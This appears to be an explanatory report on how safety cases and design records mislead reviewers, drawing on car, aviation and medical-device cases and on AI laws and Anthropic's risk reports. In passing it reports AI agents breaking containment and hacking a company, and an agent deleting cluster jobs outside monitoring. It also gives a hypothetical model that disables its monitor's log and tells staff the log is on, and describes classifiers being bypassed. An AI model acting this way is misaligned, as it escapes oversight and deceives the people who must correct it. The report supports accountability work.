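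The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) record a Japanese official explaining that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This is understandable, since Kalra and Paddock showed that no company could drive enough miles before sale to prove a low death rate. It also leaves authorities with a difficult judgement, because the draft guidance lets a maker either compare its system with a model of a good driver or define how such a driver behaves and show that the system does the same, and it ranks no approach above the others. Two authorities could therefore receive quite different safety cases for similar cars.

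The guidance is meant to reduce such differences, but it will come after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date. A European Commission paper from October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), still includes testing a safety case's suitability among the matters that need more work. The UN's rule makers thus face the same problem that arose with ISO 26262, which required a written argument before there was agreement on how to judge one.

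HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a British proposal, addresses a different gap, between the vehicle as built and the vehicle as operated. The manufacturer would submit a safety case report for the vehicle, and the operator would submit another for its deployment. The clinics in the first example would have benefited from a report like the operator's, which would have had to include the fact that nobody reads the held replies at weekends.

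### Cars and medical devices compared

| | Cars | Medical devices in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the records | Colleagues, an assessor and the carmaker; approval authorities for automated driving | FDA reviewers and inspectors |
| When | During development and before production; authorities before approval | Reviewers before sale; inspectors when they visit |
| Is an argument required? | Yes, under ISO 26262 and the UN rules on automated driving | Recommended for infusion pumps; otherwise mainly linked records |
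| How does the maker handle changes? | It analyses their effect, repeats the affected checks, and records each update under UN Regulation 156 where that applies | It reviews and approves them first, and may need a new application |
| What must a test count be tied to? | The safety requirement, its ASIL and the version tested | The requirement, the expected and observed results, and the version tested |
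| What helps with frequent retraining? | An argument that shows which claims a new model affects | A plan for future changes that the FDA approves in advance |

The medical device and car industries differ most in who reads the records. An FDA reviewer can refuse to clear a device whose maker can't explain its tests. For most car electronics, the industry chooses the assessor, and American regulators generally read the design records only after something has gone wrong, as they did with Toyota and General Motors. But the car industry requires more of the record, because the maker has to explain why the evidence is enough.

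A developer that retrains its model every month could use something from each. For the pedestrian camera, the safety argument would separate claims that depend on the model, such as how often it misses people in the dark, from claims that don't, such as how hard the brakes can stop the car. The team would then know which tests to repeat. Service history would help much less. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate about 33 million hours in the month before the next model replaced the current one. That is under 3% of the 1.2 billion hours needed for ASIL D.

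From medical devices, the developer could take the plan agreed in advance. Fixing the pass marks beforehand doesn't by itself prevent repeated attempts, though. If a model that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the team tries 12 such models whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

> 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one. The developer should also keep the results of every model it tried, because a regulator who saw only the record of the model that passed would find nothing wrong with it.

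## Cases in which design records misled reviewers

Missing, outdated and mistaken records have misled regulators, crash investigators and companies' own staff. The five cases below concern two carmakers, an airliner, a radiation machine and an AI developer. Each time, people relied on a reasonable-sounding statement or an ordinary-looking record, and a fairly simple check would have shown the problem. The coding agent's approval gate could fail in the same five ways:

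| Kind of failure | Real case | How it could happen to the approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended but not built | Toyota's throttle control | The team decides in ADR 22 to cover every delete command, but nobody writes the code for databases |
| Built, then changed | Boeing 737 MAX | The team later lets small deletions through and leaves the safety case as it was |
| Changed with no record | General Motors' ignition switch | An engineer shortens the list of forbidden commands on the server, and the version number stays at 4.3 |
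| Evidence inherited from an older product | Therac-25 | The maker cites three years of safe use of an older agent that had no permission to delete anything |
| True of the part described, silent about another route | Anthropic's biology filters | The gate works for customers, but support staff use a version of the agent that bypasses it |

### Intended but not built: Toyota's memory

After complaints that Toyota cars had sped up on their own, the American road safety regulator asked NASA to help find out whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports the results. One conceivable cause was a corrupted number in the main processor's memory. Memory holds numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and an electrical disturbance can flip a bit. A throttle setting of 20, stored as 00010100,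 becomes 148 if the first bit flips. Some chips store a few extra bits with each number to detect and correct such errors. According to slides by the car software expert Koopman (2014), NASA credited the 2005 model year with this protection, apparently because Toyota had told NASA that the memory had it.

An expert witness later disputed this in lawsuits against Toyota, one of which went to trial in October 2013. The expert had studied a 2005 Camry's source code and, drawing also on tests in the car, concluded that the car's memory had no hardware protection against flipped bits. The software was supposed to provide a second defence by keeping two copies of each critical number. NASA believed that it always did, but the expert found critical numbers with no second copy, so neither defence would have caught a flipped bit in them.

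NASA counted error correction as a protection, but the car apparently lacked it. It isn't clear how the mistake arose. Toyota's engineers may have planned error correction and dropped it, or whoever answered NASA may have had a different chip in mind.

Koopman points out that NASA had a tight timeline and limited information. Its engineers thoroughly examined the main processor's software using automated code analysis, mathematical models and SPIN, a tool that explores the possible sequences of steps in a program. But these methods test a program's logic, not whether the chip has error correction. NASA's reports also contain no analysis of the software in a second chip that monitored the first. NASA could have checked Toyota's answer about error correction by looking up the processor's part number in the manufacturer's data sheet or, if the chip was custom-made, by asking the manufacturer.

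The missing error correction doesn't prove that a flipped bit caused any crash. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that a NASA engineer said the team had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction causing large unintended accelerations. Ray LaHood, then Transportation Secretary, went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Koopman stresses that NASA had not exonerated the system. Anyone who read only LaHood's summary would have been misled even if everything Toyota told NASA had been correct.

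### Built, then changed: the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a function in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. The safety analysis that Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a limit of 0.6 degrees for this movement, HeraldNet reported. Boeing rated MCAS failures no worse than "Major", two steps below "Catastrophic", because this movement was so limited at high speeds, according to a newsletter article from SCSC (2021), a club for safety engineers. Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem.

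Boeing then raised MCAS's limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old one, and allowed it to activate in more situations, according to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*. Boeing reportedly made the change because the aircraft handled less predictably than desired just before a stall. The FAA acknowledged in a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that wrong data from a single sensor could set MCAS off. MCAS played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

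The FAA had delegated the safety analysis to Boeing. A former FAA engineer told HeraldNet that staff had rushed their review of Boeing's documents to meet certification dates. When time ran out, managers sometimes signed the documents themselves or passed the review back to Boeing. Boeing had also presented MCAS as not "new and novel" by comparing it with a tanker version of its 767, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash Boeing upheld its flight control system*. This gave the FAA less reason to look closely.

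Nobody repeated the safety assessment when the limit on tail movement rose, although a much larger movement at low speed was a different hazard and needed its own analysis. AVweb quotes the explanation that the change "did not affect the most critical phase of flight". This was plausible because the team had treated high speed, where even a small tail movement has a large effect, as the worst case, and the change did not affect that case.

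A reviewer who knew no aerodynamics could have compared one number in the safety analysis with the corresponding number in the software of the aircraft awaiting approval. A tool like Codethink's, which marks links as suspect after a change, could have prompted the comparison if somebody had linked the hazard rating to the 0.6-degree limit.

Correcting the limit might not have prevented the crashes. HeraldNet reports other faults in the original analysis, such as ignoring how several simultaneous failures would affect the pilots' reactions and using questionable calculations to lower the hazard rating. The correction would have given the FAA a reason to reopen the analysis, but the FAA might have accepted the other assumptions again.

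Delegation is also too easily blamed. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the JATR, an international panel of aviation authorities. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. On the 737 MAX, the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals independently. By that reasoning, the FAA could have left most of the work to Boeing if it had known enough to notice when an answer was out of date.

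### Changed with no record: General Motors' ignition switch

Engineers treat two parts with the same number as the same part. General Motors used one part number for the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch in every model year, so anyone who checked the number would have wrongly concluded that the switch had never changed.

The GM Cobalt's early ignition switch turned too easily. A knock could switch off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags might then fail to inflate in a crash. In late 2005 the engineer responsible for the switch, Raymond DeGiorgio, discussed a stronger spring and plunger with Delphi, the supplier. The new switch kept the old part number. DeGiorgio approved the design in April 2006, and Delphi began producing it some time after 26 June, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Automotive News Europe's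 *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) adds that Delphi had created the design five years earlier and that the change cost GM nothing.

A GM investigator trying to explain airbag failures noticed that they stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. DeGiorgio denied it when asked in 2009 (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). The unchanged part number seemed to confirm his answer, but it was poor corroboration because DeGiorgio himself had decided not to change it. A Senate Commerce Committee document attributes years of confusion among investigators to the unchanged number.

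The investigator already had good evidence from the crash data that something had changed, because the fault disappeared between two model years. The next step was to take a switch from a 2005 car and one from a 2008 car, measure the force needed to turn each, and open them up. GM could also have asked the supplier, Delphi, for its drawings and production dates, because Delphi had to know which version it was making.

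Unusually, the unrecorded change made cars with the new switch safer. But hiding it could still do harm, because knowing that a stronger spring had ended the airbag failures would have given the investigators a strong clue to what was wrong with the older cars, which people were still driving.

### Evidence inherited from an older product: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

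AECL had based the Therac-25's software on that of earlier machines. In a letter quoted in Leveson's *Safeware*, the company's quality assurance manager told a Therac-25 user that the programmers had started from the Therac-6 software and that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs were "done independently starting from a common base".

In fact, the Therac-25 also contained some routines from the Therac-20, and the manager apparently didn't know. The reuse came to light only after somebody found a Therac-20 bug related to one of the Therac-25 accidents. The more dangerous difference was that the older machines had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state whatever its software does. AECL didn't duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on the computer.

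An invented example shows how much safety record can be lost this way. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks stop all but one in 1,000 of these errors:

> With interlocks: 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = one overdose in 10 million treatments
>
> Without interlocks: 1/10,000 = one overdose in 10,000 treatments

The older machine would have a 90% chance of completing a million treatments without an overdose. The same software in a machine without interlocks would cause about 100 overdoses in a million treatments. The older machine's excellent record would be accurate, but it would mostly be evidence about the interlocks.

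A user who received the manager's letter probably could not compare the programs. Software that has been used for years also seems safer than new software, and often is. The "proven in use" argument in ISO 26262 relies on this, though it requires the company to analyse every change. Here the crucial change was outside the software, so an engineer who compared only the code could have correctly concluded that the old routines were unchanged without finding this change.

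AECL could have checked how often the interlocks on the older machines had intervened. Each intervention would have been a fault that the count of safe treatments left out. If nobody had logged the interventions, engineers could have disconnected the interlocks, with no patient in the room, and repeated the old tests. Comparing the two programs would also have revealed their shared routines before the letter went out.

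Parts of this history remain uncertain. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the account relies on publicly available documents. The case is also less typical than its fame suggests. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as ones that omit a condition the system will meet, rather than from coding errors. Inherited software can therefore be dangerous even without a bug if its requirements suited only the old product.

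Adding an interlock is not always enough. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson looks back after 30 years and observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A reviewer who finds an interlock on a diagram should ask whether it would still work if the software failed.

### True of the part described, silent about another route: Anthropic's biology filters

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) corrects an assessment from the February edition. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check conversations, to stop its main models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Its report on these safeguards describes real-time classifiers backed by offline monitoring and access controls. The February risk report discussed how easily people could find "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards.

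Neither description covered the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

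The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The log on these platforms would have been empty whatever people asked, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's test an empty log was not evidence, as it normally would be, that nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

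The classifiers did work on the routes Anthropic had described, which made its description easy to trust. A reader of the February report could find the section on jailbreaks careful, but couldn't have noticed a platform that the report didn't mention. Anthropic now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that there would be a good chance that someone claiming to have got around the classifiers had literally gone around them, without needing a jailbreak.

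To find a route that the classifiers don't check, a reviewer has to start from the servers that run the models, because every request must reach one. The company can count the exchanges on each route and compare that with the number its classifiers checked. For the feedback platforms, the comparison would have shown an average of about 12 million exchanges a month and no checks. The reviewer could also take a harmless test phrase that the classifiers have been set to block, send it through every route, and confirm that each attempt is blocked and logged. Testing only the blocking could miss a setting that disables the log.

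Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical safeguard isn't minor, regardless of the consequences. Both views can be right, since a serious fault may happen to cause no harm. Anthropic also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". According to Zvi's account of the August report, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had also been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

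### Records that later exposed the fault

In two of these cases, other records helped show what had happened. GM's redesign was not visible from the part number, but there was a signed approval for it. A list of exhibits from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) includes a GM validation sign-off for the switch, dated 25 April 2006.

DeGiorgio had denied the change in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The Fiscal Times quotes him as testifying, "We certainly did not approve a detent plunger design change". When GM later hired the former prosecutor Anton Valukas to investigate, DeGiorgio repeatedly said he couldn't remember important details, including signing an order that authorised Delphi to alter the part, as Insurance Journal (2014) reported. The investigators concluded there was "no question" he had known he was approving a change.

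The approval was good evidence because GM had produced it for an ordinary purpose, years before anyone had to defend the decision. It was also hard to find. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* reports that the investigation covered more than 41 million documents and 350 interviews. The earlier investigators would have found the change much sooner if GM had given the part a new number.

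Anthropic had lost any record of what its classifiers would have flagged, but it had kept the conversations. According to The Next Web, it had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, look through everything that people had typed during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave:

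> 1,197 flagged − 757 from Anthropic's own teams − 62 others = 378 from red-teaming

Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is much better evidence than an empty log, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would also have had an excuse for asking dangerous questions. If staff drew the 30 transcripts from those 378, finding nothing concerning in them shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 35 of the 378 were concerning. Staff could have found out whether any were by reading the other 348, which would have been a modest amount of work.

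The review could also miss a person who spread a project over many harmless-looking conversations. Each contractor averaged about 2,660 exchanges, so the shortness of individual conversations is only partly reassuring. rud.is reports that Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because steps towards a biological weapon may look harmless one at a time. The review would be stronger if reviewers read each contractor's conversations together.

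Without transcripts, Anthropic could have checked very little. rud.is describes a separate incident in which an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs from a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

We can't estimate how often design records mislead reviewers from these five cases, because we included only cases where something went wrong. We also can't tell which kind of failure is most common, since there is one case of each.

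How these cases were selected could make records seem better or worse than they are. Investigators often don't open the files until someone has been hurt, so many wrong records that did no harm must have gone unnoticed. But few people write articles about the many records that reviewers rely on and that turn out to be right. A random sample, like the 59 decision records in the earlier example, avoids both problems because the reviewer chooses the records before knowing which are wrong.

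GM faced the same uncertainty in 2014. Valukas had looked only at the ignition switch, so his report didn't show how many other parts had changed under an old number. According to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*, GM stopped letting one person order such changes without reporting them to senior staff. That would help with future parts but not with cars already on the road. GM sources told WardsAuto that the uncertainty had led the company to recall millions of other older vehicles. GM could have estimated roughly how common the problem was by comparing early and late examples of a few hundred randomly chosen parts, but it would still have had to find out which cars to recall.

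## What AI laws require developers to record

An AI developer that changed a safeguard but kept the old version number, as General Motors did with its ignition switch, could be breaking a record-keeping law, depending on what it sells and where. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of some AI systems to keep records of design decisions, changes and test results. California and New York mainly require the largest AI developers to publish documents about how they manage risk, and let them decide which engineering records to keep.

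A reviewer should ask whether each law requires the company to keep the record, whether the record must be accurate, and who may check it. A company can keep an inaccurate record, and even an accurate one does little for the public if no official may read it.

### The EU's file for high-risk systems

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its most detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. If the clinic assistant is high-risk, its maker, which the Act calls the "provider", must draw up technical documentation before selling it and keep that documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include all three kinds of engineering record.

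The provider must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and any trade-offs in the technical solutions it chose to comply with the Act. ADR 14 would cover much of this, but it leaves out the assumption that pharmacists read the held replies before releasing them. The 40-word rule belongs in the file too, because it trades safety for speed, but the team recorded it only in the changelog.

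The file must also describe "relevant changes made by the provider to the system through its lifecycle". The provider decides what is relevant, whereas the FDA's version history should cover every change. The requirement also excludes changes made by a model's supplier, because the provider didn't make them.

The provider must record its test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics, along with test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The signatures give an investigator someone to question. As with the FDA, a test count alone would not be enough, and "all test reports" should include the failures. But the Annex doesn't expressly require the provider to record which build each test used, how often each test ran or which tests the team left out. It also doesn't require the file to contain the test data, so an outsider might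 be unable to repeat the tests from the file alone.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A national authority can demand it if it gives reasons, but customers have no general right to see it. Authorities that supervise the market can also get the training and test data, and the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. A provider that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

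EU law has rules on keeping the record, on its accuracy and on authorities' power to check it, but an authority may never do so. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale, so no one outside the company may read the record until after an accident. An outside body would probably review the clinic assistant earlier, under the rules for medical devices.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the clinic team would have until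 August 2028.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company with an older product therefore has a reason to describe each change as minor, and an authority that doubted the description would have to compare the versions itself.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the clinic assistant. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Annex XI uses almost the same words as Annex IV to require that the provider document the model's key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions. The provider must also document how it tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must keep this documentation current and give it on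 request to a national authority or to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission.

Annex XI has no separate item for changes and doesn't mention signed test logs. A provider could therefore have an accurate description of its current model but no record of how it changed over time.

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must describe in detail its evaluation methods, including the criteria and results, and any adversarial testing (red-teaming). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a recognised way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

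Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company sends the AI Office a Model Report when it releases such a model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. The report is closer to a safety case than anything else in these laws, and it includes much of what a good decision record contains.

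The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident or new training that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a changelog with a date, a version number and the reasons for the revision. The company keeps its supporting documentation for at least ten years.

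The code also asks for reproducible evaluations and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more examples. Five can show the office what a test was like, but they are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If all five are acceptable, the office can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of the rest are unacceptable.

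If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. This is a better check than reading the documents because it produces evidence that the developer didn't write. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. The AI Omnibus expands the office's enforcement role further, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

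### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't apply to the maker of the coding agent, regardless of what ADR 22 contains, because it buys its model from another company.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act as passed. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and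 the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

The Act requires developers to keep very little. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the redacted text for five years, but the Act sets no similar duty for decision records, changes to the model or test results. If a transparency report leaves out a failed test, the developer hasn't redacted anything, so this rule doesn't require it to keep the result.

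The Act bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The Act gives officials no express power to inspect a developer's files or test its models. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable, describing an approach that trusts companies to manage risk while giving government the power to verify their claims. The text of the Act fits ARI's account better, and *Trust but Verify*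 itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent AI verifiers and require a state register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The audits they cover assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could approve a developer's procedures without learning much about its models. The same month, the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, which may add further checks (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026).

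### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally went much further on test records. It required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The state could also demand a copy of the developer's safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it.

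The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops both provisions and cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

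The duty to keep test records, which the amended law dropped, would have been valuable, though less than it sounds. The developer didn't have to give the records to anyone who might repeat the tests, and an outsider would also have needed access to the version of the model that the developer tested. An investigator who obtained both could have checked whether a reported result was real. Under the amended law, the developer may have discarded the test details needed for that check.

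What remains closely follows SB 53, including the rule on redacted text and the exception for good faith. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" it. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the New York office's agreement, but in California it can specify another reasonable schedule itself.

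New York has also created an office to administer the law. The office opened registration in November, and the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act a week later (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it will give the state someone to ask but no information about safety. More usefully, the office can adopt rules that require additional reporting, and this power might be broad enough to bring back some of the test records.

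| Law | Design decisions | Changes | Tests | How long to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Key choices, rationale and assumptions | Relevant changes by the provider | Procedures, logs and signed reports | 10 years |
| EU, general-purpose models | Key choices, rationale and assumptions | Up-to-date description; the code adds a changelog for the Model Report | Testing process and results | At least 10 years under the code |
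| California, SB 53 | No duty | Changes to the framework, with reasons | Published summaries | 5 years, redacted text only |
| New York, RAISE Act | No duty | Changes to the framework, with reasons | Published summaries | 5 years, redacted text only |

Illinois's law will be stricter in requiring independent compliance audits from 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

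### A decision record as proof of what the company knew

State officials could still make good use of a decision record, even though neither state requires one. Suppose the company that supplies the coding agent's model is a large developer covered by both laws, and one of its teams writes this:

> DR 71: Release with the current monitor
>
> Status: Accepted, 4 March 2027
>
> Context: During internal use, the model twice switched off the log that our monitor reads, then told staff the log was on. A better monitor would take two months.
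>
> Decision: We will release the model on 18 March with the current monitor.
>
> Consequences: We may not notice if the model switches off the log again.

The record could start a legal reporting deadline. In both states, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery. If this incident qualifies, then based on DR 71 the report is due no later than 7 March in New York and 19 March in California. A report filed on release day could be on time in California but would be at least 11 days late in New York.

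The company might argue that the incident didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The thresholds are high. When OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, California decided that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

DR 71 could matter even if nobody had to report the incident. Suppose the transparency report of 18 March describes the monitor as reliable. The company would struggle to show that this statement was reasonable and made in good faith, because its engineers had recorded the opposite two weeks earlier. If the company promised in its framework not to release a model with a known monitoring fault, DR 71 is also close to an admission that it broke the framework, which is a separate violation. A vaguer framework would reduce the company's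 legal risk, so it has a reason to make few specific commitments.

The Attorney General would have to obtain DR 71 through general investigative powers, a lawsuit, or an employee who hands it over. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report what they reasonably believe is a serious danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share its reports with directors at least quarterly, except when a report accuses the director who would receive it. Those reports could show whether the information in DR 71 had reached the board.

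In the EU, the AI Office could ask for the records behind a Model Report and compare DR 71 with the company's justification for releasing the model. If the report left out the disabled logs, the AI Office could evaluate the model, demand better safeguards or, in a serious case, restrict the model's sale.

Knowing about a risk isn't an offence in itself. ADR 14 shows that the clinic team knew about wrong doses, but also that it responded with a dose check. The May changelog is more damaging because it shows that the team removed part of the protection when it already knew about the danger.

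### How frankly engineers will write

Engineers who expect a lawyer to read DR 71 may leave out its last line, and a company can encourage such caution. A 2008 General Motors (GM) training presentation, which the US road safety regulator published in 2014, advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The Valukas investigation found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any.

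The incentive not to write a record is strongest where the law doesn't require one. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer can lawfully decide never to write DR 71, and so have no such document to explain. EU law makes this harder, because if a provider must state the reasons for its key choices, a missing or empty explanation is itself a breach. But an official can spot a missing reason more easily than a false one, so the EU's rule may lead providers to write many well-written reasons that nobody held when the choices were made.

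Frank records can also protect a company, because the good-faith exception in both states depends on what the company knew when it made a statement. A developer whose risk estimate turned out to be wrong could use dated records of its tests and disagreements to show that the estimate had been reasonable. Without them, it would have to rely on its employees' recollections. The exception therefore helps careful companies more than careless ones.

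A developer's main legal risk from its records may come from other laws. Neither state Act lets injured people sue under it, and the penalties are small for a company of this size. But a record showing that the company knew of a risk could cost it far more in an ordinary negligence case or a shareholder lawsuit. Both Acts exempt incident reports from public records requests, which should make companies somewhat more candid in them, but neither Act bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

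Engineers will most likely keep writing records but word the risks more cautiously, and have the frank discussion in a call or with a lawyer present, where legal privilege may protect it. A reviewer should therefore give extra weight to a record that contains something awkward for its author, such as "we may not notice if this happens again". If a company's records from before a law took effect are full of such remarks and its later ones have none, its engineers are more likely to have stopped recording mistakes than to have stopped making them.

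## What outside reviewers have learned from AI developers' internal records

An awkward remark in an engineer's record helps the public only if someone outside the company reads it. AI developers rarely allow this, and when they do, they usually set the terms. The best-documented example is the repeated review of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. In each report, which resembles a safety case, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has read unredacted versions of the reports and some of the records behind them.

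METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, but it was often less satisfied with the argument:

| Review published | What Anthropic argued | METR on the risk | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 is a very low risk | Agreed | Adequate, with three significant objections |
| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several smaller claims are weak |
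| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agreed | Inadequate |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low, and AI hasn't yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's own | Agreed that the risk was low | Understated the acceleration |

### A wrong answer about training

The first review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small METR team its draft report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public material that came with the draft, including samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds for autonomy.

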